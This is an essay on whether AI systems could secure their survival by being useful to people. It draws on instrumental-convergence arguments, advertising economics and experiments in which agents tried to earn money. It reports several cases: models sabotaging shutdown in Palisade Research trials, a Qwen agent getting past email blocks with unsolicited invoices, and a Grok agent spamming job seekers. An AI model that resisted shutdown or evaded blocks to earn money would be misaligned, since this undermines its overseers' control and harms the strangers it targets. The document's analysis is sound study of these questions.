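# Would AI systems trade with people and make themselves needed in order to survive and expand?

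## The argument that an AI could survive by being useful, and the reply to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computers that people own, power and repair. Writers have long asked what an AI would do if it had its own reasons to keep running. Many of the answers describe conflict, in which the AI hides from its operators, copies itself to other machines or blocks attempts to shut it down. Another answer is that it could trade, supplying something people want in return for being kept running, so that neither side would have much reason to attack the other. The usual reply is that this arrangement is only as stable as each side's need for the other, and that an AI's need for people may shrink. Both the argument and the reply are older than the electronic computer.

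Suppose an AI system runs a free assistant on the internet. The assistant drafts letters, explains blood tests and helps with homework, and tens of millions of people like it. Advertisers pay to appear beside the answers. Their money pays for computers and electricity, and whatever is left over pays for more computers, so the service grows. Few people want to switch it off, because users would lose a tool they open every day, advertisers would lose an audience, and data centre owners would lose a customer. If a government proposed a shutdown, all of these people would complain, and the system would not have to defend itself.

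The AI might have planned this, having worked out that popularity was the safest way to stay in use. Equally, a company might have built the assistant for profit and kept whichever version people liked, without the software calculating anything about its own future. In that case the trading partner is really the company. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), which presents a game-theoretic model of people and AI, likewise says that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it.

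### Trade, dependence and leverage

Trade is an exchange that both sides prefer to no exchange, whether or not they bargain in words. A user of the free assistant doesn't negotiate with it, but puts up with the advertisements, gets an answer, and may or may not come back. Mohseni doesn't require explicit negotiation either. It is enough that each party's actions affect the other.

One side's dependence on the other is how much it would lose if it had to switch to the best substitute. Suppose the assistant is worth $30 a month to a user, and a rival's free assistant would be worth $27. The user's dependence on the first assistant is then $3 a month, however many hours they spend with it. If every AI assistant vanished and the next best thing was a search engine worth $5, the same user would lose $25 a month. So people can depend heavily on AI in general but hardly at all on any one system,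 and the thought experiment is about the survival of one system.

Leverage is the ability to make the other side worse off, either by withholding something it needs or by harming it. It often comes with the other side's dependence, but either can exist without the other. An assistant that answers every request its operator passes on may have millions of dependent users and still have no leverage, because it cannot stop serving them. The operator has the leverage, since it can cut off the service. A burglar with a crowbar has leverage over a shopkeeper even though the shopkeeper doesn't depend on him.

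### Four premises and a conclusion

With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The system has a reason to keep running, or it belongs to a family of systems that spreads when its members keep running.
2. Running costs money and requires human consent.
3. A useful service can secure both the money and the consent.
4. When people rely on the service, switching it off costs them something.
5. So the system does better by serving people than by fighting them.

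In the advertising story, money and consent come together, but an AI could have one without the other. A popular service can lose money every month, and a profitable one can make enemies, as gambling machines do. Users' reliance on an AI may not protect it either, because a shutdown hurts users but the decision usually belongs to someone else, such as the operator, a court or the owner of the building, who may give the users' loss little weight or a lot.

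Premises 1 to 4 are also not enough to establish the conclusion. If they are all true, a system could survive by serving people, but it does better this way than by force only if force would be riskier or gain it less. Whether that is so depends on circumstances, which change. A system can also satisfy the premises by offering anything people keep using, even if it does them no good. A service funded by advertising, for example, has a reason to hold its users' attention whether or not they are glad of it afterwards.

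### Why a system would keep running

The best-known case for premise 1 is *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that giving an AI a harmless goal is not enough to make it harmless, because capable systems will develop certain "drives" unless designers take care to prevent them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation of the same argument, uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is unplugged, so it will act to prevent anyone from unplugging it. A system with almost any goal also has a reason to collect space, time, energy and matter, because these resources would help it achieve that goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that a nine-year-old nephew understood the argument easily, while some adults at lectures had stood up, red in the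 face, to dispute it.

The robot has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't fear death or value its existence, because staying on helps it play chess. It would have the same reason if its goal were to cure malaria or sell shoes. The general thesis, called instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different final goals have reasons to take the same intermediate steps.

Omohundro's robot, however, breaks into other machines, copies itself and steals resources instead of trading, since nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care whom it hurts. The argument from usefulness starts from the same premise but can reach a more peaceful conclusion, because theft and trade are both ways of getting computers and premise 1 by itself favours neither. If a chess robot could get its electricity at less risk by giving lessons than by breaking into a data centre, it would have the same reasons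 to give lessons that Omohundro's robot has to steal, and the same reasons to stop if the risks changed.

Premise 1 is weakest for goals that come to an end. In a discussion with readers of the newsletter Human Progress, Maarten Boudry gave the example of an intelligent drone ordered to find its target and blow itself up. One reader answered that even this drone has to survive until it arrives. That is true, but the drone needs to survive only briefly, which gives it no reason to build up a business. Boudry's wider point was that engineers can design a system's goals so that it accepts being interrupted, which evolution never did for animals.

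In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine the thesis, asking what instrumental rationality would favour in an agent whose desires were picked at random. Gallow finds some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards keeping one's present desires, but neither is quite a bias towards staying switched on. A program that cared only about its goal might readily accept shutdown if a successor with the same goal replaced it, so it would have more reason to protect the goal than to protect any particular running copy. The trade argument can be extended to cover this case, since what the free assistant earns could pay for its successors as well as for itself.

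An AI system can also persist without having any goal. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes AI systems as copying themselves through deployment, varying through training, and competing for computing power, capital and attention. The unit that spreads or dies out is the lineage, a family of AI copies that share weights (the learned numbers that fix a model's behaviour) or a training recipe. For example, a company might release two versions of an assistant and find that users return more often to one of them. It might then give that version more computers, train the next model on its conversations and retire the other version. After several rounds, most of the copies in use would have whatever traits brought people back, even if no copy ever wanted to survive.

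Planning and selection can produce the same friendly assistant, but they lead to different expectations about what it will do next. A system that helps people as part of a plan to survive may stop helping once it finds a better way to survive. A lineage shaped by selection has no such plan, and its behaviour changes over generations as the conditions for being copied change. The two explanations also need different evidence, because perfect knowledge of a model's motives would reveal a lot about whether it was planning to survive but almost nothing about whether its lineage would spread. It is a separate question whether selection favours systems that help people or merely systems that people keep copying.

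Some evidence suggests that existing models protect themselves, at least incidentally. In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to the paper's abstract, which a reader quoted in the same Human Progress discussion, several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, and some did so in up to 97% of trials after being explicitly told to leave it alone.

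Boudry objected that the same models comply perfectly when the prompt is worded differently, which looks more like role-play than a lasting wish to stay alive. Palisade's own results partly support this, since the behaviour varied with how clear the instruction was and even with where it appeared in the prompt. The reader replied that a system which blocks its shutdown only in some settings is still not indifferent to shutdown. Both seem to be right, but the trade argument requires a model that cultivates users for months so that they will defend it, which goes far beyond protecting one unfinished task.

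### The reply: the AI needs people too, and need can shift

The reply begins with another implication of premise 2. If running costs money and requires consent, the system depends on people to make its chips, repair its cooling pumps, buy its advertising space and choose not to shut it down. This gives people both kinds of leverage. They can withhold electricity, hardware or business, and they can impose costs, for example by fining the operator or seizing the machines. The users of the free assistant may have come to rely on it, but it relies on them at least as much, and they can switch to a rival at any time. So far the reply is reassuring, because each side would be worse off without the other.

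The forum post *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* goes little further than this. It describes a hypothetical superhuman AI whose only goal is to learn and grow. The post argues that this AI would notice that people supply its electricity, its electronic components and much of the novelty it learns from, so it would protect them from nuclear war and engineered viruses, much as farmers protect their cattle.

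Commenters on the post were unconvinced. One responded to the farm example by pointing out that farmers keep hens alive, but also starve ageing hens to force a last round of eggs and kill male chicks at birth because they will never lay. Being needed ensures the flock's survival but does very little for individual birds. The same commenter asked what people could still offer an AI that could repair itself with robots and had other AIs for company. Free people would remain a threat to it, so they would have to offer enough to make up for that.

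The other half of the reply is that the balance of need can change. An AI needs people less if robots and other AI systems take over the work in mines, chip factories and power stations. If this went far enough, it would produce a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that, with their chips, power and robots, could go on copying themselves if every human died. People need the AI more if they forget how to do the work it does, or if hospitals and tax offices rebuild their routines around it. The result would be one-sided dependence, in which one side would lose much more than the other if the relationship ended.

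The balance can also shift the other way. People would lose less in a shutdown if they had rival suppliers and kept their own skills in practice. A growing AI service needs more chips and power stations, so growth can make it more dependent on people while they control those. Mohseni expects the balance to tip towards AI, but grants that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI's dependence on them might not end.

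Mohseni gives the most exact version of the reply. The paper examines the hope for lasting mutualism, biologists' word for a relationship that leaves each partner better off than it would be alone. In the model, people stay better off than they were before AI only if they have enough leverage over it or if it is sufficiently aligned with them, which means roughly that its own goals include their good. Leverage comes from what the AI needs and from the costs people can impose on it. Mohseni assumes that both shrink as AI grows more capable, and concludes that from some point on only alignment can keep people better off. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, which Mohseni labels as one. Someone who thinks chip factories will need human staff for another century can accept every theorem in the paper and still not worry much about trade.

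None of this refutes the original argument for the period when an AI needs people. The dispute is mostly about how long that period will last and who will notice when it ends.

### Butler, and Farmer and Belin

Samuel Butler made both the argument and the reply in one letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, published in June 1863. Butler was an English writer who was then farming sheep in New Zealand, and he had read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published four years earlier. The letter appeared in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name "Cellarius". It describes machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals are from simpler animals, and predicts that they will succeed humanity as the dominant power on earth.

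Butler expected people to do rather well out of this at first. They would be to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off tame than wild. Machines could not eat people as people eat sheep, and they would need people to build, fuel and repair them and to break up worn-out ones for parts. Butler wrote that "our interests are inseparable from theirs" and compared the machines' dependence on people to people's dependence on animals. If every animal in Great Britain except man died while all foreign trade was cut off, Butler argued, the loss of human life would be terrible, and machines would fare as badly or worse if mankind disappeared.

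Butler added, however, that the machines would depend entirely on people only until they developed reproductive organs of their own. That seemed remote in 1863, but Butler thought it might happen because "man's interest lies in that direction", a reason that later writers have not much improved on. Machinery was already making machinery, because factory owners found it profitable. On this account, people would gradually end the machines' dependence themselves by making profitable improvements, and the machines would not have to outwit anyone.

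Butler's letter also contains an early version of selection without goals. Butler wrote that "subservience to the use of man" has played the role among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals. Watches, for example, may one day drive clocks to extinction because people prefer to carry watches. The letter ends with an extreme form of premise 4. Butler called for the immediate destruction of every machine and added that if readers thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

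Butler's letter grew into the novel *Erewhon*, published in 1872. He recalled in a preface to the revised edition that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. The novel describes a country whose people destroyed most of their machines after a scholar warned that machines would supplant them. The scholar still hopes machines will treat people kindly, because they will need them, but expects them to rule harshly. He argues that machines "serve that they may rule". People who adopt each better machine prosper and those who don't are ruined, so there is never a good time to stop, and the machines eventually become the masters. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has more recently made a similar claim, that people may surrender control to AI slowly, while it helps them.

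More than a century later, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin described the idea in biological terms. In *Artificial Life* (1990), they predicted that artificial organisms able to reproduce and evolve would emerge within fifty to a hundred years. The early ones would not be self-sufficient. The computer viruses of the 1980s, for instance, evolved mainly because programmers rewrote them. Farmer and Belin did not think this dependence disqualified them as living things, since many natural organisms cannot exist without others either. They described the relationship as a symbiosis in which one species edits the genome of another "for the mutual advantage of both", and observed that people had in a sense always done this with technology, as when engineers change the blueprints of cars and the cars evolve.

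The symbiosis could end once the products themselves controlled the blueprints and became what Farmer and Belin called "self-modifying, autonomous tools". Like Butler, they expected commerce to bring this about, and they thought the economic incentives made it unavoidable. One of their examples is a NASA study group that looked into machines that would mine aluminium on the moon and use some of it to build copies of themselves. The group concluded that 100 metric tons of equipment would be enough to start the process. It was planning something close to a self-sufficient machine population to get cheap building material for a space station.

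Lo and Zhao open with Butler's sentence about kind treatment and treat it as a conjecture to test. They add a condition that Butler did not consider. Even an AI lineage that depends completely on people gains nothing by helping them if people support unhelpful lineages just as much.

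## Whether a free service could pay for an AI's existence

Premise 2 was that running an AI costs money and requires consent, and premise 3 was that a useful service can secure both. The part about money became easier to check in February 2026, when OpenAI began showing advertisements to people who use its ChatGPT assistant for free. OpenAI has investors, staff and paying customers, which an AI looking after itself might not have, but free ChatGPT is still very close to the assistant in the thought experiment.

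### The break-even condition

A service that lives on advertising covers its costs when

N × (a − c) ≥ F

where N is the number of users, a is the yearly advertising revenue per user, c is the yearly computing cost of serving one user, and F is the fixed costs, which stay the same however many people use the service. Salaries are a fixed cost, and so is training the model. Suppose a is $8, c is $5 and F is $300 million. Each user then leaves $3 over, and the service needs 100 million of them.

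If a is smaller than c, no number of users is enough to cover the service's costs, because each new user adds to the loss. This would be a problem for an AI that hoped to survive by being liked, since somebody else would have to cover losses that grew with its popularity.

### ChatGPT's free version

OpenAI said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that it was showing advertisements to help fund the large amount of infrastructure needed for the free version and Go, the cheapest subscription. Each advertisement is a labelled card below the answer. OpenAI says advertisers cannot influence the answers or see private conversations.

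Within six weeks, OpenAI's American ad pilot was earning more than $100 million a year, on an annualized basis, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). On August 31 OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the annualized rate had reached $1 billion, with tens of thousands of advertisers and sales in more than 40 countries. In early December its chief financial officer said the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). All of these figures project sales from a recent period over twelve months, so the one from the busiest shopping days of the year probably overstates annual revenue.

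*Can Advertising Fund Free AI?*, an October 2026 working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, puts advertising revenue at about $1 a year per free user and the cost of the computing needed to answer that user's questions at about $5 (reported in Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). The numbers come from OpenAI, according to the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026). So a − c was about −$4, and OpenAI would lose about $4 billion a year on a billion free users, before salaries.

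The gap seems to have narrowed since then. By October ChatGPT was reaching 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Divided among them, $3 billion is $2.50 each. The figure per free user must be somewhat higher, because some of those people pay for plans without advertising. If serving a free user still costs $5, advertising at its seasonal peak was covering roughly half the computing bill.

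OpenAI's projections for 2030 are much higher. They imply revenue of about $40 per free user, which would leave $35 after today's computing costs. Fixed costs are harder to pin down, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. At $35 each, about 1.3 billion free users would cover that amount, which is not far from the audience ChatGPT already has. Whether a free service could pay for an AI's existence therefore depends almost entirely on whether revenue per user can rise that far.

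Meanwhile, other income and investors' money keep the free version going. OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, so advertising made up roughly 6% of it even at the Cyber Monday rate. The company also has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source who spoke to Forlini, enough to cover nearly three years at this year's rate of cash burn. A free AI service can evidently last a long time without breaking even, provided that its owner is willing to keep funding it because it expects free users to become profitable later or doesn't want rivals to have them.

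### What an advertisement in a chat is worth

At $25 per thousand views, an assistant could earn $5 a year from a user who saw 200 advertisements, or about four a week. Few people would stop using a free service over that. The difficulty is finding companies that will keep paying that rate to reach a billion people, many of them in countries where advertising is cheap. ChatGPT's advertising cost $60 per thousand views when it was new, but the price fell to $25 within weeks, according to *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026).

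The price of ChatGPT advertisements may fall further. Kaiser and Schulze found from online shops' sales records that a visitor who arrived through a ChatGPT advertisement brought in $0.89 on average, against $2.45 for a visitor from a Google search advertisement. Of the 102 advertisers with complete revenue data, 82% had made no sales from their ChatGPT advertisements. The largest publicly known account paid $1.72 a click. At that price, a shop gets back 52 cents in sales for every dollar it spends. To match the return on Google's advertisements, a click would have to cost about 26 cents.

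The 52-cent figure depends on what one account paid, and other advertisers may have paid less or had better results. OpenAI cites an online retailer whose sales came to three times its spending on ChatGPT advertisements over 28 days. Still, advertisers don't usually keep buying advertisements that lose them money for long. If the price per view fell by the same factor as the price per click, ChatGPT would have to show each user about 25 advertisements a week to earn $5. That is fewer than most people see on a search engine or a social network, so the study doesn't rule out a free service that pays for its own computing, though it makes $40 per user look unlikely.

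OpenAI could try to make each advertisement more valuable by working it into the answer, but Schulze warns that users might then stop trusting the answers. There is already weak evidence that advertising reduces how many people follow ChatGPT's unpaid recommendations. OpenAI introduced advertisements country by country and did not start in the European Union until late August, so the researchers could compare countries with and without them. In countries with advertisements, ChatGPT's unpaid recommendations sent shops an estimated 6 to 8% fewer visitors. The visitors who still came bought as often as before.

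*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of a similar tension. Advertising can pay for a more capable assistant, but it also reduces how much that capability helps users. For example, people who worry about privacy tell the assistant less about themselves and so get worse advice. A better assistant makes its advertisements more valuable, but users also lose more when advertisements interfere with its help. In the model, advertising can bring a useful service to more people while leaving others worse off, including subscribers who never see an advertisement.

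For the survival argument, this means that raising money can conflict with keeping people's consent. An AI service short of money could show more advertisements, or more intrusive ones, and lose some of the goodwill that was supposed to protect it. Legislators' consent matters too. In the United States, Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

### Light chat and heavy agent use

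Unlike OpenAI, an AI system whose only goal was to keep running would not need to train new models. It could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so its fixed costs would be small. The investor Tomasz Tunguz has calculated what such a service would need to earn. He assumes that four Nvidia B200 chips, rented for $4.50 an hour each, can together serve 300 people at once, half their theoretical maximum. The chips would then cost $18 an hour, or 6 cents an hour for each user.

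An advertisement beside search results sells for about $38.40 per thousand views, so one view earns 3.84 cents and a user has to see one every 38 minutes. An ordinary web advertisement earns $3.12 per thousand views and has to appear every three minutes. Tunguz also allows for unsold space and the advertising network's share, which might leave $1.50 per thousand views and require an advertisement every 90 seconds. Tunguz says players of simple mobile games already see about one a minute.

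Costs are much higher when the AI works as an agent, carrying out a long task such as writing and testing a program. Tunguz estimates that a coding agent uses 10 to 20 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, as a person chatting. If costs rise in proportion, the same arithmetic gives the intervals below, with ChatGPT's June price added for comparison.

| Use | Computing cost per user-hour | At search prices ($38.40) | At ChatGPT's June price ($25) | At web-page prices ($3.12) |
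|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light chat | $0.06 | one ad every 38 minutes | one every 25 minutes | one every 3 minutes |
| Agent work, 10 times the tokens | $0.60 | one every 4 minutes | one every 2½ minutes | one every 19 seconds |
| Agent work, 20 times the tokens | $1.20 | one every 2 minutes | one every 75 seconds | one every 9 seconds |

Light chat can therefore pay for itself on paper. The calculation assumes that the chips stay busy. If they served 75 people on average instead of 300, each person would have to see four times as many advertisements. It also assumes that advertisers want to buy the space. A company will pay to reach someone asking which boiler to buy, but probably not someone who wants help with long division. Because anyone can download the same model, a successful service would soon have imitators showing fewer advertisements.

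Advertising alone can't pay for agent work, and Tunguz agrees. Someone who has given an agent a two-hour task has also probably left the screen, and advertisements are worth nothing if nobody sees them. Tunguz suggests combining a $10 monthly fee with eight advertisements a day, which would cover about two million tokens a day. The agent has to charge for its work if use is heavier than that.

### Agent A and the Automaton

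An agent that sold its own work might not need a company to support it. In one online thought experiment, an engineer's pet project called Agent A starts with a web browser, a digital wallet and $50. It earns $40 for a freelance job building a web page and spends $30 on computing, for a profit of $10. Its maker has told it to start a copy of itself whenever its balance passes $150, give the copy $50 and teach it what Agent A has learned. At $10 a job, Agent A would pass $150 after ten more jobs.

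The break-even condition still applies, with jobs in place of users, but the margin is thin. Agent A would make no profit if one client in four refused to pay, which would cut its average income per job to $30, or if its computing bill rose by a third. Cheaper computing would help, but it would also help every other agent bidding for the same jobs, and some would lower their prices. Even according to the source of the thought experiment, agents at the time got stuck too often to support themselves this way.

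In February 2026 a group called Conway Research released *Automaton*, an attempt to make the story real in software. Automaton creates its own cryptocurrency wallet and pays for its own server and for the language model that makes its decisions. When its balance gets low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks. When the balance is nearly gone, it looks for any source of income, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful Automaton can fund a copy with its own server and wallet. Its written rules forbid fraud and spam and put not harming anyone above its own survival.

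Conway Research advertises the Automaton as the first AI that can earn its own existence, but its description of the project includes no earnings figures. The software has a command that lets the creator add funds, so an Automaton that has run for months may have been running on its creator's money. Conway Research also provides the servers and models that Automatons pay for, so it can take in money from Automatons that never find a customer, as long as somebody keeps adding funds.

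In *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, a critique of the project, COAI Research doubts that the rules would constrain the agent. They rely on ideas such as harm and genuine value, which the agent has to interpret for itself, and an agent about to run out of money has a reason to interpret them loosely. COAI Research thinks current versions are probably too weak to do serious damage. Experiments give some support to its worry about what agents do when money is short, although the agents' survival wasn't at stake in them.

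### What agents earned when they tried

Bottleneck Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran the first of two such experiments in July 2026. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes how an OpenAI model took charge of GutCheck, a simple iPhone app with 61 users, for 24 hours. The experimenters named the agent Saul and gave it its own Mac, an email account, $350 and unlimited use of the model. They told it to grow the business as much as possible.

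Saul made several legitimate changes to the app and then spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise it. It couldn't post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site for new products, and login errors stopped it from buying advertisements from Apple and Meta. It sent many emails to people who had tested the app. In the last twelve hours it changed the price six times and ended by giving the app away. It also spent $99.50 on a campaign to hire fifty testers, with an incentive for them to buy the app. At the end GutCheck had 66 users and no new revenue.

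Some of this was bad luck, because the bank's system for issuing cards was broken. Bottleneck Labs admitted it had not tested the system properly. But Saul also lost three hours to a crash because it did not notice that a web browser had used up the computer's memory.

In the second experiment, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models from different developers $300 and a Mac each. They had 72 hours to think of a business and make as much money as they could. Between them they sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. They ended with no users and no revenue, apart from $5 that the Grok 4.5 agent paid itself.

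The agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's software for faults. When email providers blocked its messages, it got around the block by using the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices to the people being billed. It sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350. Its recorded reasoning shows that it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was a legitimate sales technique. Grok collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and offered to rewrite their CVs. One of them then started a thread to ask who else was getting the spam. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

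The seven agents used about $2,800 of computing, or roughly $130 a day each. To cover this with search advertisements, an agent would have to show one every 25 seconds, day and night. The computing costs are based on commercial prices for leading models, which are well above the cost of running an open one. Almost all of the agents chose to sleep most of the time, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

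Three days is a short time to start a business, and many people with $300 would also have earned nothing. OpenAI and its competitors have since released newer models. But attempts with more time have also had trouble. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public log of an AI called Tally, which has $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000 honestly. It sells a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. By the end of the second day, it had had 24 visitors and no sales. It had also come across another AI that had been selling similar kits for about 200 days and whose website still listed its revenue as $0.

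Agents have done better when people supplied the premises and the customers. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests agents in real businesses, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. With newer models and stricter procedures, it lost money in far fewer weeks. But Claude didn't have to find a building, a bank or curious customers with money to spend, and human workers stocked the shelves.

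### Customers, banks and landlords

Much of what stopped the other agents was difficulty reaching people, which had little to do with how clever they were. The Qwen agent did useful work for at least one person, who posted that its software check was worth trying. But strangers mostly ignore unexpected emails, and the websites where a new business might introduce itself try to keep bots out, so a better product isn't enough by itself.

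An AI also needs people to handle its paperwork. A person had to open Tally's accounts because an AI legally cannot take some of the steps at a bank. Under present law, an AI cannot sign a lease or own a company itself, so a person or a firm has to do it. Whoever rents out the servers can also end the rental. Conway Research avoids some of these limits by using cryptocurrency and servers that an agent can rent without a human account, but its Automatons then depend on Conway Research for somewhere to run. They also need customers, most of whom don't pay in cryptocurrency.

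A willing person can remove most of these obstacles. Saul wanted to promote GutCheck on a forum for people with irritable bowel syndrome, so it emailed its founder, Jeffrey Roberts, who gave permission. When an anti-bot check blocked Saul, it asked Roberts to post the message instead, and he agreed. An agent with a few such helpers and a human business partner could probably make a lot of progress toward paying for itself, but the partner would hold the bank account and could close it at any time.

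### Honest and criminal income

Making money through crime requires fewer permissions than running a legal business, and some early estimates of what AI agents might earn assumed they would commit crimes. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how agents might spread without anyone's approval. It calculated that agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the existing market in business email scams, where a fraudster poses as a supplier or manager and asks for a payment. This was an estimate of how much money was available, and did not establish whether agents could compete with human criminals for it.

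An AI agent could meet the break-even condition by paying for its server with stolen money, but it would lose the consent that premise 2 also requires. Fraud victims have a reason to call the police, and no reason to object when the agent is shut down, as people who liked its service would. Its bank and server host then have reasons to cut it off, if only to stay out of trouble themselves, so the agent has to hide and keep moving as its accounts close. The Qwen agent's invoices had this effect on a small scale. Recipients complained, and the experimenters switched the agent off before it had earned anything.

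The difference has exceptions. A criminal agent might have accomplices who wanted it to continue. It's also possible that nobody would need an honest agent to continue. For example, the client who paid Agent A $40 for a web page already has the page and would lose nothing if Agent A disappeared the next morning.

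## Whether people's reliance protects a system from being switched off

According to Premise 4, people who rely on a service lose something when it is switched off. Agent A's client could lose it without noticing, but a widower who talks to an AI companion every evening would notice, as would a clinic that has let an AI take over its appointments. Such a loss protects the system only if it is larger than whatever people would gain from a shutdown and matters to the person who controls the switch.

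### Emerson on power and dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) argued that power belongs to a relationship rather than to a person. A foreman may dominate the apprentices but defer to the bank manager, so calling the foreman powerful means little without saying over whom.

In this account, A's dependence on B increases with how much A cares about the things B helps A to get. It decreases with how easily A could get them elsewhere, and the cost of going elsewhere counts too. An employee with other job offers depends less on the present employer, provided that taking one of them doesn't mean a three-hour journey. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. Emerson then sets the two equal:

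power of A over B = dependence of B on A

In one of the paper's examples, two children, A and B, have only each other to play with, so they take turns. A third child then moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. Emerson predicts that A, who now needs B less, will slowly come to dominate B, even if none of the children understands why. Similarly, a new AI supplier can make an old one matter less to its customers, even if the old one works exactly as before.

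Emerson assumes that each side can grant or refuse what the other wants. An assistant that can't refuse lacks this power, but it might still benefit from its users' dependence, because they would lose something in a shutdown even if nobody had threatened them. Similarly, a council will hesitate to close a footbridge that hundreds of people cross every day.

The weaker side can make such a relationship more equal in four ways. It can care less about what the other side supplies, find other suppliers, make the relationship more valuable to the stronger side, or join with others so that the stronger side has no one else to deal with. Emerson distinguishes these from getting used to the other side's demands. Users who no longer mind the advertisements in a free assistant, for example, still depend on it as much as before.

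### When people would switch a system off

Emerson left it to experiment to determine exactly how need and alternatives combine. If everything has a value in money, however, a simple rule follows. People keep a system running while

H < (V − V′) + S

where V is what the system is worth to them over some period, V′ is what the best substitute would be worth, and S is the switching cost, meaning the time, money, skill and data they would lose in moving. H is the harm they expect from the system over the same period, beyond any they would expect from the substitute. The right-hand side is their dependence on the system.

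The free assistant described earlier was worth $30 a month to a user, a rival assistant was worth $27 and a search engine was worth $5. Over a year, a user who moved to the rival would lose $36 of value. If moving files and learning to use the rival costs another $20, the user's dependence on the original assistant is $56, and the total for ten million such users is $560 million.

Now suppose engineers find a flaw in the assistant that has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of damage during the year. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the users as a group would be better off without the assistant. With the same flaw but no rival, each user would have to fall back on the search engine and would lose $300 in value, plus the $20. Their combined dependence would be $3.2 billion, so they would do better to keep the assistant running while somebody looked for a repair.

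If the rival had the same flaw, switching to it would not make anyone safer. People could avoid the danger only by giving up AI assistants altogether, which would cost $3.2 billion, more than the expected harm. People therefore have more reason to tolerate a danger that all AI systems share than an equal danger found in only one of them.

The people who would suffer the harm, those who would lose the service and those who decide on a shutdown are rarely the same, though the rule treats them as one group. If the operator earned $5 a year in profit from each user, a shutdown would cost it $50 million, and it might give little weight to the $560 million that its users would lose. An operator that lost money on every free user, as OpenAI recently did, might even save money in the short run by ending their service. A regulator might count harm to people who had never used the assistant.

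Nobody can measure these quantities directly, either. Users may not know how much they depend on a service until it disappears, and its operator may find out only when they complain.

### AI in general, a product, a company or a model

People who say they couldn't work without AI rarely mean one particular model. Their reliance might protect AI in general, a product such as ChatGPT, the company that sells it, or the model the product currently uses. These can have very different chances of survival, because a model is easier to replace than a whole technology.

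The case for premise 4 is strongest for AI in general. *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, an opinion piece from the Mercatus Center, compares AI to the American highway system. Some urban freeways damaged the neighbourhoods they cut through so badly that the federal government now helps pay to remove them, but removal is difficult because so many people depend on the roads. The piece predicts that lawmakers will eventually be unable to "kill AI" because too many people will benefit from it and no single body will control it.

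The comparison with a freeway works well for AI in general, because firms and towns can arrange themselves around a technology as they do around a road, but it is much weaker for any one model. A city can't replace a freeway overnight with another on the same route. OpenAI did roughly that to ChatGPT's users in August 2025, when people who opened an old conversation found a different model continuing it.

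Even successful AI companies retire their models quickly. According to its list of planned shutdowns, OpenAI will stop offering GPT-5 to outside developers on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after launching it. OpenAI names a replacement for almost every model on the list.

### GPT-4o and the protest that saved it for six months

Most ChatGPT users talked to GPT-4o until August 7, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing the older models from the app. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave no notice period. Complaints spread across Reddit and X. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and said the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By August 12 all paying users could choose it again.

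Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) gives the best account of why people objected to GPT-4o's removal. It examines 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from between August 6 and 14. Two researchers read every post and sorted them by theme. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something like one, and about 13% described it as part of the writer's work. About 6% did both. One user had treated the model as a partner in a creative business and called its removal "a huge blow to business". Others were angry mainly because nobody had consulted them about the removal.

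The posts came from only 381 accounts, at a time when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, according to Willison. They are evidence of the protesters' reasons, but not much evidence of how common those reasons were. More than half of the posts fitted none of the themes.

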